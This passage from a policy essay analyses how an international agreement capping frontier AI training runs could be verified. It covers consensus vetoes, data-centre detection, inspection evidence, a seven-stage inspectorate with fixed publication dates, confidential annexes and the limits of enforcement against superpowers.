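Both findings become pending, because a member's hold has that effect however far the evidence exceeds the cap. The host can keep either finding pending for six months, or nine with an extension, and then object. Other governments on the committee could see that one hold was reasonable and the other wasn't, but they couldn't act on that. The public might not hear of either.

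### Where the host state could stop the case

The host could also intervene long before the committee considered a finding. It could reject the people proposed for the panel, as China and Russia did with the Iran panel. It would usually have a plausible reason, because many of the best-qualified inspectors would have worked for a competitor, even though checking a company's calculations takes less skill than building its model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and they quote the head of an Amazon AI lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power for a leading model.

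If the panel got its experts, it would still need evidence. The utilisation figure that decides the 30-day case is in the company's own logs, which the host government could refuse to hand over. The panel would then have to assume a figure, and the host could object that it was only an assumption. Another government might have intelligence about the run, but a panel that relied on it would face the same complaint Russia made about American intelligence on North Korea.

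The host could object again when the panel wanted to publish its finding. It would have a more respectable reason than Russia had in 2018 or 2020, because competitors could use the number of chips and their utilisation to work out how efficiently the company trains its models. The panel could leave those figures out, but then nobody could check its calculation. A leak wouldn't help much either, because newspapers would report that inspectors thought the company had broken the cap, and most readers couldn't tell whether the evidence was like the 30-day case or the 90-day case.

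The committee would need the host's consent to declare a breach, whatever standard of proof the panel used. The 90-day finding would easily meet the chemical weapons investigators' standard of "reasonable grounds", and the 30-day finding might. A panel that insisted on definitive evidence, as the North Korea panel did, might not report a breach in either case if it had not seen the logs.

Finally, the host could block any response in the committee and veto it in the Council. It could defeat the case by blocking it at any one stage. Other governments could still act on their own, for instance by refusing to sell the company more chips, but few of them make anything the company needs.

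### How AI differs from oil

North Korea had no seat on the committee that dealt with its oil imports, and relied on Russia and China to object. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so in an AI case the accused state would probably be a permanent member. The United States pressed hard for a finding on North Korea's oil, but it would have as much reason as China to block a finding about its own companies.

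Large data centres are easier to find than smugglers' tankers. Scher and colleagues think that those with more than 100,000 H100s or the equivalent are hard to hide, because of their size and power consumption, and that intelligence services could probably locate ones a tenth as large. But outsiders can't easily see whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, which a cap on training doesn't limit. Some data centres also belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which may not want any monitoring.

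AI compliance should be easier to judge in one respect. Nobody had a complete record of the fuel that reached North Korea, but inspectors might be able to establish the number of operations within days from a developer's logs, if they could trust them. An innocent company could clear itself quickly, so a government that withheld the logs would look more suspicious than Russia did when it demanded details of 89 tanker calls. Under consensus, though, the committee couldn't hold the refusal against that government unless the government itself agreed.

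Delay also matters more for AI. At 40% utilisation, the data centre in the example reaches the cap in 29 days, so during a six-month hold it could complete six more runs of that size, or three at 20% utilisation. A late decision on North Korea's oil could still have stopped later deliveries, but a late finding about a training run can't undo the training, and anyone with a copy of the model can keep using it.

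The draft by Scher and colleagues requires an accused state to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. But it sets no deadline for the Executive Council to rule on the dispute, so an accused member could answer on time and then withhold its consent indefinitely.

A long hold could also leave the cap out of date. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the hold began would need about 4.4 × 10²⁵ when the hold ended nine months later, less than half the cap. An agreement that restricted research, as theirs would, might slow this decline. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but after thirty days the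 change needs the consent of both the United States and China.

### The case for accepting consensus

The United States and China may refuse to join unless decisions require consensus. The American government has rejected global control of AI in general, so it seems very unlikely to accept a body that could outvote it on whether an American company had broken the rules. China might well take the same view if a Chinese company were accused. An agreement without either country would leave out much of the most advanced development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

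A government that dislikes the process can also leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI. Either side could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty, alleging American non-compliance. If a body forced through a finding against a superpower, that superpower might leave.

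This argument is persuasive about responses, because no great power will readily let others decide whether to shut down its data centres, but it is weaker about findings. The United States and China both belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where neither can stop the staff from reporting facts. They might refuse similar terms for AI, which matters more to their economies and armed forces, but their membership shows that they don't always insist on a veto over findings.

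A blocked finding can still inform governments. All fifteen committee members would normally read the panel's report before anyone stopped its publication. Scher and colleagues' draft would require the technical body to give everything it learns to both the United States and China. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that once leaders understand that a race to build superintelligence endangers everyone, the threat of conflict "may be enforcement enough". In that case, a formal ruling would add little, because each government would already know what the other was doing and have good reason to stop racing.

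Shared information works well for the 90-day run, because both governments can do the sum and get the same answer. With the 30-day run, one government might assume 50% utilisation and see a violation, while the other might assume 20% and see a run at half the cap. Scher and colleagues' draft lets a state with "credible evidence" of a violation take protective action without a prior finding by the Executive Council, including sabotaging or bombing a data centre as a last resort. They chose short deadlines, hoping that states would wait for a ruling. If a member blocked the ruling, its rival would have to decide alone whether 38% was enough.

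## How could an AI agreement separate technical findings from political responses?

Inspectors could check much of what an AI agreement would limit, now or in the near future, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists. They could establish how much computing power a developer has, where its chips are, and whether it uses them to train new models or run existing ones. They could also check where the training data came from and whether the developer followed its declared safety tests. Nobody can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings, so a cap on the size of training runs would be easier to police than a ban on dangerous abilities.

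Governments don't need to approve technical findings. An agreement could let inspectors report and publish them on a fixed timetable, and have member states vote only on the consequences. No AI agreement works this way, so any design has to draw on older treaties and researchers' proposals.

### What inspectors could establish

Inspectors would first have to find the data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants, which satellites can see. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

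The table also shows how long each site, at 40% utilisation, would take to reach a cap. It assumes a developer can't link several small sites into one.

| Chips | Can outsiders find the site? | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes; it is difficult to hide | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner conceals it | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Much less often | 8 years | 29 days |
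| 100 | Hardly ever from outside | 79 years | 289 days |

A site small enough to escape notice would need years to break a cap of 10²⁶ but could break a cap of 10²⁴ in a month. A stricter cap may therefore be safer in theory but much harder to verify. Deliberate concealment makes verification harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Sales records help somewhat. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

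A developer that declares its data centres must also show what the chips did there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Inspectors could use the power meters, for example, to count the hours the chips worked. They would then calculate how many operations the chips could have done in that time if used efficiently, and compare the total with the work the developer declared. A large gap would suggest that the chips had also done undeclared work.

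An honest developer with inefficient software could show the same gap, so Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help developers reach the assumed efficiency. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly quickly, but that states could probably get round the technical devices without much more research. (Theirs is a working paper that has not yet gone through peer review.)

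*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, but somebody still has to check the resulting raw evidence against the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors could review the code and data behind monitored training runs, though this reveals nothing about work in a secret data centre. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), visits to data centres are feasible now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

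Governments could test some verification methods before they have an AI agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests doing so through export controls. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers at known locations, which limits how far it can be from them. Building verification into the chips themselves is much riskier. Experts' estimates in the UN brief range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

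Inspectors could therefore report a lot about large sites, especially declared ones, but very little about small hidden ones. Their results would often be ranges, but meters and logs should make those ranges much narrower than any estimate from satellite data.

### A design in seven stages

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run the inspections, what would trigger a response, and how states would settle disputes. The table shows one possible way to fill these gaps, using rules from older treaties and published drafts. Where neither offers a rule, the table marks the entry as an inference, based mainly on the sanctions record. Days are counted from the opening of an inquiry, and the numbers are illustrative.

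The design needs a board large enough to judge a superpower without that superpower's vote. Scher and colleagues propose a two-member council, but excluding the accused from it would leave the accuser to decide alone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a better model, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member Board, which reserves 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology. An AI board could reserve seats for the states with leading developers.

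| Stage | Who acts, and by what rule | If states deadlock | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing inspectors | Two thirds of the board elect a director, who hires the staff | The current director stays | Nuclear agency; staying on is an inference |
| Opening an inquiry | Any member state can demand one, unless three quarters of the board object within 12 hours; the director can also open one | The inquiry opens | Chemical Weapons Convention; the director's power is an inference |
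| Gathering evidence | The host state admits inspectors within 24 hours | Inspectors report a refusal as a breach in itself | Scher and colleagues; Baker and colleagues |
| Closing the report | The director signs a draft by day 30 | No state has a vote | Nuclear and chemical weapons agencies; the deadline is an inference |
| Publishing | The director publishes the report and the reply on day 45 | No state has a vote | Inference |
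| Declaring non-compliance | A majority of the board, without the accuser and the accused | There is no ruling, but the report stays public | Nuclear agency; Chemical Weapons Convention for the exclusion |
| Responding | Modest measures start on day 60; governments decide on graver ones | Modest measures continue | Partly Scher and colleagues; the automatic start is an inference |

The agreement itself would give the inspectors a mandate with no end date, so that no permanent member could close the inspectorate by vetoing a renewal. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a body of 40 experts who assess evidence about AI and publish reports but don't set or enforce rules, according to The Next Web (2026). An inspectorate would go further and report whether particular states had kept an agreement.

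The choice of inspectors needs more protection than a vote on the director. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the accusing and the accused state must approve the inspection team. The technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent some last-minute quarrels, but an accused state could still refuse everyone, as China and Russia did with the Iran panel. A limited right of objection would be safer, though this is also an inference. Each state could strike, say, five names from a common list every January, before anyone knew which country the inspectors would visit.

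Scher and colleagues also limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which would protect a state from harassment. But governments may be too cautious to request inspections, as the unused challenge inspections for chemical weapons suggest. The director's power to open an inquiry addresses this problem.

### Publishing on a fixed date

A fixed publication date takes away an accused government's main leverage over a report. In 2018, Russia could press the North Korea panel to change its report because the panel needed Russia's consent to publish. If a report comes out on day 45 regardless of objections, a government can't withhold consent until a paragraph is softened. The Security Council sets dates for its panels to submit reports, but not for publishing them.

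A government could still try to stall by withholding its developer's logs, so on day 45 the director would publish whatever the inspectors had, with a list of the evidence they had requested and not received. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that a refusal hides something worse. Later evidence could go into a supplement. The director should withhold only secrets and anything that might identify a whistleblower.

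The accused state would see the draft on day 30 and have 15 days to answer. If the state pointed out a mistake, the inspectors would decide whether to correct it, and the published report would list every correction and the state that requested it. The rest of the answer would appear unedited beside the finding. The International Atomic Energy Agency did something similar with Iran's objections, but the idea of listing corrections is inferred from the 2018 dispute over the North Korea report.

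Forty-five days is much shorter than a nine-month hold, but the data centre with 100,000 chips would still have reached a cap of 10²⁶ two weeks before the report came out. A report on this timetable would expose such a run but might not stop it.

### Ranges instead of verdicts

The inspectors would report a range, their level of confidence and the assumptions behind both. For the 30-day run in the earlier example, they would give the range of operations, the 38% chance of a breach and their assumption about utilisation. A government that disagreed could then dispute that assumption or hand over the logs to settle the matter. A bare verdict of "no definitive evidence", like the North Korea panel's, would give it no reason to do either.

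Baker and colleagues expect some findings to stay ambiguous and list steps for dealing with them. Inspectors could first ask for clarification, then focus their checks on the suspicious site, and later ask to see more sensitive material. In an emergency, they could demand that the developer switch off some of its chips. The extra checks take up the developer's time, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

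Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer could carry out a serious violation through several ambiguous ones. If a company made five such runs, each with an independent 38% chance of breaking the cap, there would be a 91% chance that at least one broke it. The figure would be lower if the runs shared the same utilisation, as one company's runs may well do. Inspectors should therefore publish a running record for each developer as well as separate findings.

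### Keeping secrets without hiding the result

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping their code, data and efficiency secret. A confidential annex could contain these details, while the public report gave only a range for the total number of operations. Competitors could estimate the number of chips from satellite images and divide the total by that number to estimate the company's utilisation, but a wide range would tell them little they hadn't already guessed.

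Inspectors may not need to see secret information directly. The UN brief describes chips that can run a program on private data and reveal only the result, after both sides have reviewed the program. It warns that some governments' hackers may be able to break this protection, and suggests data centres that rival states would build and guard together. Baker and colleagues propose that the most sensitive tests return only a yes or no, because any further detail would help inspectors but could reveal something valuable.

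Somebody outside the inspectorate should be able to check the confidential annex. The board could choose three experts from states that are neither accuser nor accused. They would read the annex under supervision and state publicly whether it supported the finding. This would be a weaker check than publishing the annex, but much better than asking the public to trust a finding without seeing the evidence. The proposal for three readers is an inference, while the duty to protect commercial secrets comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection agreements.

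### Who votes, and what follows automatically

The board's vote would decide whether the state had officially broken the agreement. Neither the accuser nor the accused would vote, so on a board of 35, a declaration would need 17 votes if the other 33 members all voted. An accused superpower could still pressure friendly states, but it would have to persuade many of them. Even if it succeeded, the report would stay public and the modest measures would continue.

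Those measures would start on day 60 if the inspectors put the chance of a breach at 90% or more. They might include more frequent inspections, extra meters, and a delay in approving the company's next large training run. Three quarters of the voting members could stop the measures. Governments would already have made the political decision when they agreed on the list, much as the Security Council consented in advance to humanitarian payments.

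A compulsory halt doesn't belong on that list. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that discovers a run above the cap must stop it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. At the H100 rental price of $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues use in one calculation, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost $144 million. The developer could use the chips for permitted work in the meantime, so the real loss would probably be smaller, but it is still too large to impose without a vote.

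Governments would still decide on sanctions, chip seizures and military action. The design keeps the Security Council veto because no great power seems likely to give it up.

The separation isn't perfect. Consequences follow from a 90% finding but not from an 85% one, so inspectors who feared a row with Washington or Beijing might settle on 85%. Publishing the calculation would make this easier to spot, though the assumptions would involve a good deal of judgement.

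### Would powerful states join, and stay?

The United States probably would not accept this design at present, given its government's hostility to international control of AI, and the design does nothing to change that. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States also rejected a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons because it might have exposed commercial secrets. A confidential annex would help with that concern but not with the general objection to outside control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of inspection methods, assumes substantial political will, and the seven stages require the same assumption.

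The argument that states would leave after an unwelcome finding is weaker, because states also leave agreements in which they are never outvoted. Russia suspended New START, a nuclear arms treaty, in 2023, even though the treaty's commission decided by consensus. Russia had already stopped inspections in August 2022, and its main stated reason for the suspension was Western support for Ukraine, according to Wasil and colleagues. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while inspectors were still confirming that Iran was complying.

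Consensus may still make leaving less tempting, and two cases are too few to rule that out. An agreement could reduce the damage from a departure by requiring the departing state to accept any inquiry already under way until its notice period ends. This is an inference, and a state determined to leave might ignore the requirement.

### Politics in the staff and the thresholds

Governments that can't edit a report will fight harder over who writes it and what counts as a breach. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set fixed caps on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A 90-day run on 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation would use about 300 times the lowest cap but less than a third of the highest. Inspectors could agree on every fact about that run and still have to call it legal under one agreement and a gross violation under another.

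The design moves this argument earlier but doesn't remove it. This helps somewhat because states that set a cap in advance don't know exactly whose companies will exceed it. But an AI cap can't stay fixed for long, since developers need fewer computing operations each year to reach the same level of ability. Someone would still have to choose a formula for lowering the cap, but the board could then apply it every January unless three quarters of its members voted against the change. That way, one state couldn't block an update.

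The staff are also open to political pressure, and keeping the current director in office during a deadlock only partly solves this. It prevents the inspectorate from being left without a director, but gives states that like the director a reason to prolong the deadlock. Governments could also cut the inspectorate's budget.

### Automatic measures and innocent developers

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose developers do 200 large training runs in a year and two of them exceed the cap. The inspectors' method catches both but also flags 5% of the legal runs. It would flag about 12 runs, 10 of them legal.

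A second, independent method with the same error rate would clear nearly all of those ten, so about four in five of the remaining flags would be correct. The automatic measures should therefore require two kinds of evidence, such as meter readings and staff interviews. The two must be independent, because if both relied on the same wrong guess about utilisation, the second would repeat the first one's mistake.

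Some innocent developers would still face extra inspections. That seems acceptable as long as the automatic measures stay modest, because inspections can end as soon as the developer clears itself, and the board could compensate it for the delay. The need to keep automatic measures modest is another reason to leave compulsory halts to a vote.

### Findings that nobody acts on

Investigators identified the Syrian air force as responsible for gas attacks, and Syria's main penalty was losing its voting rights. If AI inspectors reported repeated breaches by a superpower and little happened, other states might conclude that only weak countries have to obey, and might even start hidden programmes of their own.

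Failing to report violations also carries risks. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the ban until defectors exposed it, as Wasil and colleagues recount. If findings are published, other governments can learn of a violation and act on it without the board's permission. Withholding chips would probably be the most effective response. According to the UN brief, TSMC of Taiwan alone makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a few governments could greatly slow a developer that kept breaking the cap.

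This would work against most countries but probably not against the United States, whose companies design many of those chips and whose support Taiwan depends on. China would be easier to cut off from foreign chips, but American export controls already restrict its supply, so there would be less left to cut off after a finding. The modest measures would also depend on the accused government letting inspectors in. Against either superpower, the design can produce a credible public finding but has no way to make consequences follow from it.
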